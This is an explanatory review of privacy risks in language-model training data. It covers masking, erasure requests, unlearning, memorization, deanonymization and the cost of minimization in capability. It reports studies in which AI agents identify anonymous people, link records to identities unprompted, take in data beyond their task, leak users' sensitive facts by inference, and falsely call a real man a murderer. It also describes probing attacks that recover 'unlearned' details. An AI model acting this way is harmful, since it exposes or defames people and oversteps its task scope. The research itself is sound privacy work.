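Dolma's developers came closest to testing how much filtering and masking reduce leakage. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on versions of the corpus that handled personal details differently, for example by deleting them or replacing them with placeholders. They found no effect on the models' performance, but they didn't measure leakage. Masking affected only one document in 5,000, so an ordinary leakage test might not have detected a difference.

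Planted details would make the effect of masking easier to measure. Apertus's developers planted passages up to 128 times to study memorization, but they used old books, which are of little use for testing masking. Hubble's invented biographies would work better because they contain personal details. Researchers could run Privacy Filter on the biographies before training, then compare the resulting model with one trained on the originals. The test would need biographies in many formats, because a filter that recognizes the email address in one standard biography will probably recognize the addresses in all of them.

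## What happens when one person's details are removed later?

Suppose a filter misses Hanne Dekker's phone number, a developer trains a model on it, and Hanne finds out. In Europe, she can ask for deletion under Article 17 of the GDPR. According to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), her request needs one of six grounds, for example that the developer processed the number unlawfully or no longer needs it. The developer can refuse for any of five reasons, such as freedom of expression or a legal claim. If the developer broke the law when building the model, regulators may also order it to erase part or all of the dataset, or to retrain the model, according to *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* by the law firm CMS.

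Deleting the number from the corpus does not change a model that has already trained on it. For the model itself, the developer has three options:

- **Retrain:** train a new model from the start on the corpus without the number.
- **Unlearn:** adjust the existing model so that it behaves as if the number had never been in its training data.
- **Block:** leave the model's parameters alone and stop the number from appearing in its output.

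Retraining is the most complete option if the developer finds every mention of the number. It costs about as much as the original training run, so a developer would probably handle requests in batches. Blocking is much cheaper, but Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* that the original parameters still hold the information.

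### Removing some addresses exposes others

Retraining without Hanne's details protects her, but it may expose someone else. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, mainly on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia passages to which they had added email addresses from the Enron corpus. Each address occurred once, and the researchers checked that, before fine-tuning, the model did not already produce it.

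They then gave the fine-tuned model 25,000 prompts, each ten tokens of random web text, and generated 256 tokens after each one by greedy decoding. They counted an address as extracted if it appeared in both the output and the training data. The prompts were unrelated to the people concerned, so the test shows which addresses the model outputs without being asked for them, not whether a stranger could get Hanne's address by asking for it.

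Next, they deleted every extracted address from the training text, fine-tuned the original GPT-2-XL again on what remained, and repeated the same prompts. The retrained model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first model had not. The researchers deleted those too and repeated the process. The fourth retrained model produced no addresses, though other prompts or random sampling might still have extracted some.

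The addresses that surfaced in later rounds had been close to extraction from the beginning. Borkar and colleagues measured the first model's perplexity on each address, which is lower when the text is more predictable to the model. Addresses that only later models produced had low perplexity, similar to those the first model produced, while addresses that no model produced had higher perplexity. This helps explain which addresses surfaced, but not why deleting other addresses caused later models to produce them.

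Retraining can give slightly different results even with identical data, because the hardware does not perform every calculation in the same order. To check whether this explained the new addresses, the researchers trained five more models on the full text, with the same starting parameters and data order. In all five comparisons, the models trained after a deletion revealed more unique addresses than these controls.

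The control rules out hardware noise, but deleting addresses also changes the text, which could disturb training more than the hardware does. When Borkar and colleagues deleted a random tenth of the addresses instead of the extracted ones, new addresses surfaced too, so any change to the data may cause part of the effect. The researchers always deleted addresses in batches. Removing only Hanne's details from a corpus of trillions of tokens would presumably disturb a model much less, but they did not test that.

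### The onion effect

The idea that deleting one layer of exposed data uncovers another comes from earlier work on image classifiers, models that label pictures. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on 50,000 small images and ran a membership test, which guesses whether a given image was in the training set. When set to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 images from outside the training set, the test correctly identified 1.5% of the training images.

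The 5,000 most exposed images accounted for most of these successes. Among the other 45,000, the test identified only 0.1%, so deleting the exposed images should have cut the success rate 15-fold. But when the researchers deleted them and trained new classifiers, the test identified 0.6% of the remaining images. Many of the images it identified had been safe while the more exposed ones were in the training data.

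Most of the deleted images were outliers, such as unusual or mislabeled pictures. Carlini and colleagues suggest that once these are gone, the next most unusual images become the outliers. They ruled out several other explanations, including duplicates and the smaller size of the dataset. The effect also remained when they replaced the deleted images with new mislabeled ones, so freed-up capacity in the model doesn't explain it.

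Deleting 5,000 random images made almost no difference to the classifiers, but deleting random email addresses exposed others in GPT-2-XL. The two experiments measured different things, though. The image experiment tracked an overall success rate, which can stay the same while some images become more exposed and others less. Carlini and colleagues warn that people whose data is most exposed may also be the most likely to request deletion, so granting their requests could shift the risk to others.

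### Adding other people's addresses

Borkar and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which more people's details enter the training data. They made ten versions of the Wikipedia text. The first contained a tenth of the addresses, and each later version added another tenth. They fine-tuned a separate model on each version and generated text by sampling at random from the most probable tokens.

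The model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57, and the model trained on all of them revealed 283. Some increase is inevitable, because the second model had twice as many addresses to reveal. But the added addresses also put the existing ones at greater risk. The model trained on all the addresses revealed over seven times as many from the first tenth as the model trained on that tenth alone. In 41 of 45 such comparisons, the model trained on more addresses revealed more of the existing ones.

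One likely reason is that a model trained on more addresses writes addresses more often, which gives it more chances to produce a real one. If the same holds in pretraining, a filter that masks most of the email addresses in a corpus also partly protects the people whose addresses it misses.

This can be true even though removing addresses exposed new ones in the deletion experiment, because the total number of exposed addresses can fall while a few people's addresses become extractable for the first time. It also seems to conflict with another result. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models memorize each detail less when the fine-tuning set is larger. However, they enlarged the set by adding whole documents, whereas Borkar and colleagues inserted more addresses into the same passages, so addresses made up a larger share of the text.

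### Addresses that surface later

Continued training can also expose an address long after the model has trained on it. Borkar and colleagues saved a copy of the model after each tenth of its training and ran the extraction test on every copy. Some addresses could be extracted soon after the model had trained on them. Others, up to a third of the total in some settings, could be extracted only later, even though the model had not trained on them again. The researchers call this assisted memorization.

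Suppose a model trains on Hanne Dekker's email address, hanne.dekker@gmail.com, and doesn't reproduce it. Later it trains on the addresses of Hanne Visser and Joost Dekker, which each contain part of Hanne Dekker's address. This reinforces both parts, and the model may now write her whole address.

Three tests support this explanation:

1. The researchers took four addresses that had surfaced late and repeated the training in between with different text, seven times for each. On average, the addresses surfaced in only 36% of these trials, so most of the time they needed particular text to bring them out.
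2. They collected 177 addresses that had surfaced late, deleted the recent training text that contained matching names, and trained that stretch again. All but 10 of the addresses stopped coming out.
3. They compared late-surfacing addresses with others that had the same first name but never surfaced. A simple statistical model could tell them apart with 94% precision and 87% recall. The best predictor was how many pairs of adjacent tokens an address shared with the most recent text.

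The second result is a little weaker than it looks. In the first test, replacing the text at random stopped the addresses from surfacing about 64% of the time, so some of the 167 would probably have stopped anyway. Deleting an equal amount of unrelated text would have been a better comparison. Still, 94% is well above 64%, and the third test suggests the same cause.

Wei and colleagues found that models forget early details they don't see again, which is the basis for the advice to place sensitive text early in training. Assisted memorization complicates that advice. Borkar and colleagues also saw constant forgetting, but some forgotten addresses came back when later text shared fragments with them. Early placement is therefore safest for details that have little in common with later text, and common names and email domains recur throughout a web corpus. If a developer tests a model once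 and Hanne's address doesn't come out, it may still come out after the next round of training. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) found that even training on harmless facts can make memorized addresses easier to extract.

Borkar and colleagues studied fine-tuning, where models are trained on a small dataset and memorize easily. Their deletion experiment used GPT-2-XL, which is small and old. They also found assisted memorization in Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, and it was less prominent in smaller versions of GPT-2. All the experiments used email addresses, which are built from names and domains that many people share. A phone number has fewer meaningful fragments, so training on later text may be less likely to make a model reveal it.

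### Does unlearning remove details or hide them?

Because retraining is expensive, researchers have developed many methods of unlearning. Most continue training the existing model with a different goal. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted text less probable. Preference methods such as DPO train the model to favour another answer, like "I don't know". RMU disrupts the activations, or internal numbers, that the model computes while processing the unwanted text.

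Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 19 variants of such methods in *PrivUn*. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on news articles and on contact details from Enron's emails, then applied each variant to a fifth of the contact details. For comparison, they trained another model on the news alone. The table shows the share of targeted details they recovered by asking directly, by adding a few examples to the prompt, and by asking after a little further training. No details were targeted in the first two models, so their rates cover all the contact details. The last column is a score for answering questions about the news.

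| Model | Direct question | With examples | After further training | News score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Trained without the details | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| DPO | 0% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 10.0 |
| RMU | 0% | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |

All three methods in the table pass the direct test, so a developer who only asked for Hanne's details would conclude that the model no longer held them. After further training, the models treated with gradient ascent and DPO revealed more than half of the details. The model treated with RMU revealed about as little as the model trained without them, but it lost most of its ability to answer questions about the news.

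The model trained without the details still gave 13.1% of them after further training. It may have guessed some from the usual format of company addresses. It could also have learned some in pretraining, since Enron's emails are public. The baseline for the other models is therefore 13.1%, not zero.

Hu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using invented people, whose details no model could have seen before. They fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers, then applied five unlearning methods. After one form of gradient ascent, a model answered questions about the targeted postcodes with nonsense, but the researchers still recovered about 97% of the postcode information by examining the probabilities it gave to possible answers. The same probing recovered nothing useful from a model that had never trained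 on those postcodes.

That figure comes from only five people's postcodes, and the probing requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which users of a commercial chatbot usually don't have. One removal method, which lowers the probability of the unwanted text more cautiously, resisted most of the probing, though traces remained. Settings that made recovery harder often damaged the model's other abilities.

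In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026), Goel, Ritter and Gurevych likewise found that simple tools could still read information about the forgotten data from a model's internal activations.

Passing a forgetting test in one language is weak evidence that a model has deleted what it was made to unlearn. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) made a Llama 3 model unlearn facts about invented authors in English. The model then passed a standard forgetting test in English, Spanish and Italian, and in Hindi written with Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi script. The test checks whether a model behaves like one that never learned the facts, so a failure doesn't prove that anyone could extract them.

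Unlearning also tends to affect people other than the one who asked for removal. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, gradient ascent targeted a fifth of the details but suppressed the other four-fifths about as well. That may be welcome when all the details are private, but it is a problem when a model should lose one person's details and keep another's.

Most of these experiments tested details that models had learned in fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues tested details from pretraining, using Hubble's largest model and biographies that had appeared 256 times. They tried three methods to make the model forget half of these biographies and keep the rest. None succeeded, and each one that weakened the model's memory of the targeted biographies also weakened its memory of the others.

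## What can a model reveal about someone who was never in its training data?

Suppose a developer removes every trace of Hanne Dekker from its training data before training a new model. The model can't recall her phone number, but it may still infer facts about her from text in a prompt, find her details on the web, repeat what a user has told it, or produce false claims about her.

### Working out facts from clues

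If someone complains online about always getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn", a model can guess that they live in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce attribute inference, which it then tests on 520 real Reddit profiles.

The researchers read the profiles' 5,814 comments and recorded whichever of eight facts they could work out, such as age, location and income. They kept the 1,066 answers they were reasonably sure of and asked nine models to guess the same facts. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, matching the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time with its first guess and 95.2% with one of its first three. Its first-guess accuracy ranged from 98% for sex to 63% for income. It was 86% for location, which the model had to name without a list of options.

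These figures measure how often the models agreed with careful human readers, because the Reddit users never confirmed the answers. The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to mention personal facts. They checked whether the models had memorized the comments, and found that they had memorized only a few common quotations and web addresses.

Data minimization can do little about such guesses, because they depend on general knowledge. To stop a model from placing the driver in Melbourne, a developer would have to remove information about Melbourne's traffic rules from the corpus.

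Masking the comments themselves helped only partly. After a commercial tool removed places, names, dates, ages and numbers, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest facts, which the comments often stated directly, but only from 69% to 62% on the hardest, though there were only about twenty of those.

All these clues were in the prompt. Inference from text that a model saw only in training may be harder, since Hubble's developers got weak results when they tested whether models could infer personas from chats planted in the training data.

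### Why removing details leaves clues

Clues to a masked fact can survive because facts about a person are related. The table shows five invented records from a travel survey. The organizers removed the names from all five records and the district from the last one.

| Record | District | Way to work | Hobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harbour | Ferry | Chess |
| 2 | Harbour | Ferry | Running |
| 3 | Hill | Tram 4 | Chess |
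| 4 | Hill | Tram 4 | Football |
| 5 | (removed) | Tram 4 | Beekeeping |

Both of the other people who take Tram 4 live in Hill, so the person in record 5 probably does too. Filling in a missing value this way is called reconstruction. Someone who knows that Hanne is the only beekeeper in the survey can tell that record 5 is hers, which is called re-identification. Together, the two steps reveal roughly where she lives. Removing the district from every record might not help, because a tram map also links Tram 4 to Hill.

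Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, tested how well minimization protects against both. They turned the legal principle into an optimization problem. Let *k* be the number of values that stay in the dataset, *L* the error of a model trained on all the data, and *L*′ the error of a model trained on the minimized data. The goal is to make *k* as small as possible while keeping

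*L*′ − *L* ≤ α

where α is the largest loss of quality the developer will accept.

One algorithm could discard more than 80% of the values in bank customer records while losing only 2% in accuracy, but privacy did not improve to the same degree. For most algorithms, re-identification remained almost perfect on images of handwritten digits when only about a fifth of the values were left. Some reconstruction was possible even in the smallest datasets.

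A value can be unnecessary for a task because other values imply it. An algorithm that removes unnecessary values will therefore remove some of the easiest ones to reconstruct.

Ganesh and colleagues got better results when they built privacy directly into the algorithm. On the digits, prioritizing the removal of the most distinctive values cut the re-identification risk by more than half with no further loss of accuracy. Deleting whole records at random also worked well against re-identification, because a deleted record can't be matched to anyone.

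In the main tests, the attacker had the minimized dataset itself and, for re-identification, the original records to match against it. The results therefore apply most directly to a stolen corpus. They come from tables and small images, not language models, but a masked web page has the same weakness, and a language model can supply the equivalent of the tram map.

### From clues to a name

Enough clues can single out one person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. All of them had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. After removing the links and other direct identifiers, the researchers gave a description of each user to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for almost all the rest.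 Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

People who link to their real names have less reason to hide clues, so the success rate would probably be lower for those who want to stay anonymous. The same approach appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, though the researchers couldn't confirm those matches.

The models may also have memorized some of the Hacker News comments. Lermen and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because the models did better when they reasoned for longer. Wen and Li (2026) examined the role of memory more directly in *AgentDoxx* by turning web search off.

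Wen and Li chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to public pages about themselves. A language model used facts from those pages to write an invented interview with each person, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. The best models identified 47% to 48% of the people when they could use search. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, identified 15% to 28% without search.

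A model without search is unlikely to name the right person unless its training data linked the name to matching facts. Removing pages about these people from the corpus could therefore lower the 15% to 28% rate without search. The effect on the rate with search is less clear, because search might find many of the same people. Two of the models found about as many correct names through search results as they had proposed before seeing any results.

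Masking again gave limited protection. Wen and Li masked names, places and organizations in 143 interviews where at least one model had previously identified the interviewee. Average accuracy fell from 75% to 62%, and the best model still identified 85% of the people. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones lowered the average to 34%, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

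Models can also identify people when nobody asks them to. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on anonymous records along with a second source that named people and shared some details with the records. In one test, the user asked only for an ordinary analysis, and Claude 4.5 still linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. In another, GPT-5 had to find one person among 1,000 anonymous Netflix users from just two film ratings with slightly altered scores and dates. It succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for a method designed for the task. The models could do both tasks by comparing the files they were given, without having trained on data about the people.

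### Details found through search

If someone already knows Hanne's name, a chatbot with search doesn't need clues. *Profiling for Pennies* compared its audit agent with human experts, who found about 15 facts per person in 18 minutes, all correct. Running on GPT-4o, the agent found more than four times as many in five minutes, with a few errors, though it refused 30% of the requests. The test used 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, chosen as a worst case because academics have unusually detailed public profiles.

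Search can also bring up people the user hasn't named. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, asked four models with web search to recommend estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers in several European countries. About 26% of the 2,400 answers named an individual, with rates from 9% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 38% for Grok 4.5. The true rates are probably higher, because the software used to detect names missed more than a third of the known names in a check. Answers that named someone were more likely to cite the person's own website or a listings site.

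Most of these professionals presumably want customers to find them, so the rates don't apply to private people. Żatuchin, who works at Rankfor.AI, also collected 939 professionals from LinkedIn, and the models named only 26 of them. The study doesn't distinguish between names that came from search results and names the models had memorized.

### Details that users supply

An assistant may also have access to a user's past chats, emails and files, which can contain details that were never in any training data. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, tested whether assistants reveal such details. They invented users whose stored histories pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes or money trouble. The assistants then answered routine messages from other people about hotels, travel or meals, and a separate model tried to guess the sensitive fact from each reply.

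In one example, an assistant booking a hotel asked for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. It never mentioned diabetes, but the recipient could easily guess it. The table shows the results for assistants instructed to protect privacy.

| Model | Reply stated the fact | Recipient could infer the fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
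| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

Each case counts as a leak if any of five replies revealed the sensitive fact, so a single reply leaks less often than these figures suggest. In the second column, the recipient gets three guesses, and the figures subtract the cases where those guesses were right even though the assistant had no sensitive records. Huang and colleagues counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without using the sensitive fact.

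Agents also read more than they need. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) reports that all ten agents it tested took in data outside the scope of their task, at rates from 7% to 52%, and that agents that completed more tasks generally took in more of it. Minimization could help here, but it would have to limit which files an agent can open rather than what goes into the training corpus.

Details from chats can reach the training corpus too. Mireshghallah and Li found that, in 2025, the main AI companies trained on consumers' conversations unless users opted out. OpenAI reserved the right to train on any conversation in which the user rated an answer, even if that user had opted out. Leaving chats out of training would keep a later model from memorizing them, but it would not stop the assistant from revealing details from them while helping that user.

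### False statements about real people

A model can harm someone by making false claims about them. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man as a convicted murderer of two of his children. The story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. noyb argued that the story violated the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate.

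Removing personal details from a corpus could make such errors more likely. If the corpus contains Hanne's name but no facts about her, a model that answers a question about her can only produce a plausible guess. In *Profiling for Pennies*, DeepSeek V3 answered every request without search and made about three claims per person. The researchers couldn't confirm any of them as true of that person. Qwen3 Coder avoided most such errors by refusing 97% of the requests.

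These results fit the idea but don't test it, because the researchers didn't vary the training data. No one appears to have published a direct test. Hubble's models would work for one, since only half of them were trained on the planted biographies. Researchers could ask both groups about the same invented people and count the false claims.

Search doesn't reliably prevent errors either. When DeepSeek V3 could search the web, only 3% of its claims were correct, far below the rate for GPT-4o. Wen and Li also found that when the right name was in the search results but the model gave a different answer, it named the wrong person 82% of the time. That person then risks being linked to someone else's interview.

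### Is verbatim repetition overrated?

Mireshghallah and Li divide privacy incidents into five types to support their complaint that researchers focus on the wrong routes. The table shows the share of papers they found on each type.

| Incident type, in their terms | What happens | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Training data leakage via regurgitation | A model repeats its training text | 48.4% |
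| Direct chat leakage via uninformed consent or compromised provider | A company exposes users' chats, for example in a data breach | 43.6% |
| Indirect chat and context leakage via input-output flow | An assistant passes on private information it has access to | 2.0% |
| Indirect attribute inference | A model works out facts from clues | 5.8% |
| Direct attribute aggregation | A model gathers scattered public facts | 0.2% |

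Training-data minimization mainly addresses the first type, and Mireshghallah and Li consider part of that type overrated. They argue that earlier research shows no significant privacy risk from models repeating pretraining text verbatim, especially when the text appeared in the data fewer than four times. They point out that developers train on huge, varied corpora and usually make few passes over them.

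The results from Hubble and from Kandpal and colleagues mostly support them for text that appears only once. The threshold of four is harder to apply to a person's details. If Hanne's phone number is in fifty unrelated documents, the number is repeated even though each document is unique, and Hubble's reworded biographies suggest that a model can learn such a detail. The threshold is also lower for larger models, which need fewer copies.

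Passwords are another kind of sensitive text that often repeats. Mireshghallah and Li cite a scan that found about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in a web archive used for training. About 63% of them appeared on more than one page.

A low rate of verbatim repetition is also a poor measure of association recall. Luo and colleagues found that prompts with a person's name almost never produced contact details, but they tested small, older models. In Wen and Li's experiment, newer models without search identified up to 28% of people from a description. The models had to produce a name from facts rather than a phone number from a name, and the subjects had published a lot about themselves. Still, the experiment shows that current models can memorize links between people and facts that a test of verbatim repetition would miss.

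## What does minimization cost in capability?

A developer deciding how far to minimize training data has to weigh the gain in privacy against what the model will no longer learn. The effect varies widely between methods. Deduplication usually saves money, while differential privacy can leave a model only as capable as models trained without it years earlier.

### Removing repeats costs almost nothing

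Researchers often measure a language model's general quality by its perplexity, which shows how well it predicts text it has not trained on. For a text of *n* tokens, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log Pr(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁) )

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Lee and colleagues found that deduplication left perplexity about the same or improved it, in some cases by 10%. On Wikipedia articles, their 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without exact repeats had a perplexity almost three points lower than the one trained on the original corpus, even though it had seen less text. Repeat runs of a smaller model differed by only about one point, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Deduplication shrank the datasets by up to 19%, which saved more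 training time than the deduplication itself took.

The deduplicated models did worse on held-out pages that had near-copies in the original training data. This is hardly a loss of capability, because the original model had already trained on almost the same pages. Such overlap can make a model look much better than it is. Transformer-XL, an older model, had a perplexity of 10 on test sentences with near-copies in its training data and 24 on the others.

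Repetition helps a model recall facts without looking them up. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored about twice as much per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times instead of 100. Lee and colleagues accept that some tasks require memorization, such as answering questions from memory, but they did not test whether deduplication harms performance on them. They also note that deduplication may delete an author's credit but keep the content, because the credit line often repeats across pages.

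Perplexity can miss a loss of factual accuracy. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) compared two models fine-tuned on the same articles, one of them with differential privacy. The private model often had lower perplexity but made more false claims. Deduplication probably does little harm to a model's knowledge of well-known facts, such as the capital of France, because thousands of differently worded pages state them. The risk is greater for an obscure fact that appears mainly in copies of one article.

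### Contact details are cheaper to mask than names

Few tasks require a private person's phone number. A model can learn how clubs recruit members just as well from "To join, ring [PRIVATE_PHONE]" as from the original line. But it can't learn who discovered polonium from a sentence in which a filter has masked "Marie Curie". If the filter also masks birthplaces, employers and dates, little of a biography remains. OpenAI's filter avoids some of this loss by leaving most details about public figures alone, but software can't always tell a minor novelist from a private person.

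In their experiment with GPT-2 and court cases, Lukas and colleagues also found that broad masking raised perplexity on unseen cases from 9 to 16. Much of that increase may be intended, because court cases are full of names, and a model that has never seen those names will predict them badly. Masking personal details in the output of the model trained on the original text raised its perplexity to 14. On a logarithmic scale, that is about three-quarters of the whole increase. The remaining quarter is probably a better estimate of how much broad masking harmed the model's predictions of ordinary text.

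Perplexity also doesn't show whether a particular task needs the missing details. A birth date, for instance, gives a patient's age, which can change the right medical advice.

For pretraining, the evidence is less direct. Dolma reports no effect on performance, but its rules applied to only about one document in 5,000. *Apertus* masked a few types of identifier and left out websites that blocked AI crawlers. The table compares the Apertus models with others of similar size. The middle column gives the average score on six tests of language understanding, and MMLU is the multiple-choice exam also used in Hubble.

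| Model | Language understanding | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8% | 61.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.4% | 71.9% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 75.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69.8% | 83.3% |

The smaller Apertus model roughly matches OLMo and Llama, but the larger one falls well behind on MMLU. Filtering is unlikely to be the cause, since both Apertus models were trained on filtered text and only the larger one has such a large gap. The developers suspect they set the larger model's learning rate too low. The models differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of masking, but it does show that a developer can mask the details that matter least for capability and still train a competitive small model.

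### Which subjects suffer when websites are left out?

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled test of source exclusion, using 1.5-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. One model was trained on the full collection. The training data for another left out every site that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which removed 8% of the tokens. Many of the largest excluded sites covered news, science or health. The data for a third model also left out 1,158 news publishers, which removed about 4% of the remaining text.

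Average accuracy on ten general benchmarks was 42.5% for the model trained on all the sites, 42.8% without the sites that had opted out, and 42.6% without news publishers as well. These differences are too small to mean much. The 0.3-point gain from removing the opted-out sites depends on one benchmark, WinoGrande, where the score rose by five points, probably because of noise. Without WinoGrande, the model trained without those sites would be 0.3 points behind.

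Losses appeared in narrower subjects. The model trained without the opted-out sites did worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on false claims written to mislead language models. To test the effect on medicine, Fan and colleagues took a model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the opted-out sites and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the excluded medical sites. Including them raised accuracy on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a shorter experiment, with 100 billion tokens in total, including them slightly lowered the first score and barely raised the second. Adding back mathematics and science sites made no difference to scores on a test of school and college science.

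Removing news publishers did not lower scores on political claims or on facts that change over time. Fan and colleagues think this is because other sites republish articles and report the same facts. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words or tokens with a *New York Times* article. After the researchers removed the opted-out sites, including the newspaper's own, 0.267% still did.

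The same repetition weakens source exclusion as a privacy measure. A developer can drop a website with little loss of capability if other sites repeat its facts, but those sites may also repeat Hanne's phone number. When the researchers prompted the models with the openings of *New York Times* articles, the model trained without the opted-out sites produced a longest run of copied text that was on average only 8% shorter than that of the model trained with them. It also answered questions about the articles slightly less accurately, at 27.5% compared with 28.9%.

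Excluding people-search sites should reduce capability less than excluding medical publishers, because people-search records concern private people whom general benchmarks don't cover. Fan and colleagues didn't test this.

### Does accuracy require memorization?

Minimization has so far mostly reduced capability only slightly, but *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical argument that a model can't be fully accurate without memorizing some of its training data. The argument starts from the fact that many datasets have a few common subjects and a long tail of rare ones. A model may see a rare subject only once in training and then need it later.

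Suppose a model trains on 1,000 sentences that each give a plant's flowering month. On average, half of the sentences are about ten common plants and half are about 500 rare ones. Each rare plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the subject of any given sentence, so on average 184 of them never appear, 184 appear once, and 132 appear more than once.

New questions follow the same pattern, so each rare plant is the subject of 0.1% of them. The plants that appeared once therefore account for 18.4% of the questions, and the plants that never appeared account for another 18.4%. If one plant's flowering month doesn't help predict another's, even the best model can only guess for the plants that never appeared. A model that also ignores the plants that appeared only once gets about 37% of the questions wrong instead of 18%, not counting lucky guesses.

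A single mention of a plant isn't enough to determine whether information about it will be useful later. Some plants mentioned only once may practically never come up again, and it would be more efficient not to store those mentions. But to avoid gaps in its knowledge of the useful plants, a model must store the useless mentions as well.

Feldman measures how far a model has memorized an example's label, such as a flowering month, by comparing two training runs:

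memorization = Pr(correct after training with the example) − Pr(correct after training without it)

The theorem then puts a price on failing to fit examples that appear once:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of such examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average share of future cases that concern something seen exactly once. In the plant example, τ₁ is 1/1,000 and the number is 184, which gives the extra 18.4%. Feldman also considers a case with 50,000 examples where the *i*-th most common subject has frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples have a subject that appears only once, and a model that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the minimum.

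Experiments give the theory some support. Feldman and Zhang found that removing memorized examples from image datasets made the resulting models significantly less accurate. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites work on language as part of the supporting evidence but says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets.

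### When even irrelevant details must stay

Some details that a model memorizes are useful, such as the month a plant flowers. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) constructed tasks in which a model must also memorize useless details to be accurate.

In one task, every record is a long list of yes-or-no features and belongs to a group. Members of a group share some features and differ at random in the rest. The model has to identify a new record's group. If the training data includes only one member of a group, the model has no way to distinguish the shared features from the random ones, so it has to retain information about nearly all of that member's features.

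Another task is a simplified version of language modeling. Each group has its own string of random bits, and each training example shows the beginning of one string, possibly with errors. The model then gets the beginning of the same string, cut off at a different point, and must predict the next bit. Because the test's cutoff is unknown during training, the model has to store all of its one example of that string.

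Brown and colleagues prove that with *n* examples of *d* bits each, any model close to the best possible accuracy on such tasks satisfies

*I*(*X*; *M* | *P*) = Ω(*nd*)

The left side is the information the model *M* holds about its training data *X*, beyond what follows from the true pattern *P*. The right side means this amount grows at least in proportion to the total size of the data. The theorem doesn't imply that anyone can extract the information. But the researchers' attacks on simple classifiers trained on artificial data of this kind recovered, on average, more than 97% of the bits in examples that were the only ones from their group.

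### Why phone numbers don't have to stay

Neither theorem shows that a model needs Hanne's phone number. Brown and colleagues' argument applies only when the learner can't separate useful information from irrelevant information. But a developer can often recognize a phone number before training starts and mask it, and the model can still learn from the rest of the club's page.

Feldman's argument depends on the model later being asked about the same subject, as when it has stored a plant's flowering month and someone asks about that plant. Storing Hanne's number helps only with requests for that number, and the developer wants the model to fail at those.

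The theory is more relevant to details that nobody can sort in advance. For example, the only account of a rare drug reaction might be a forum post that also gives the patient's age, job and town. Age may affect the reaction, and so may the job if it involves chemicals. The town is probably irrelevant, but nobody can confirm that from a single post. A filter that removes all three may remove medically useful information.

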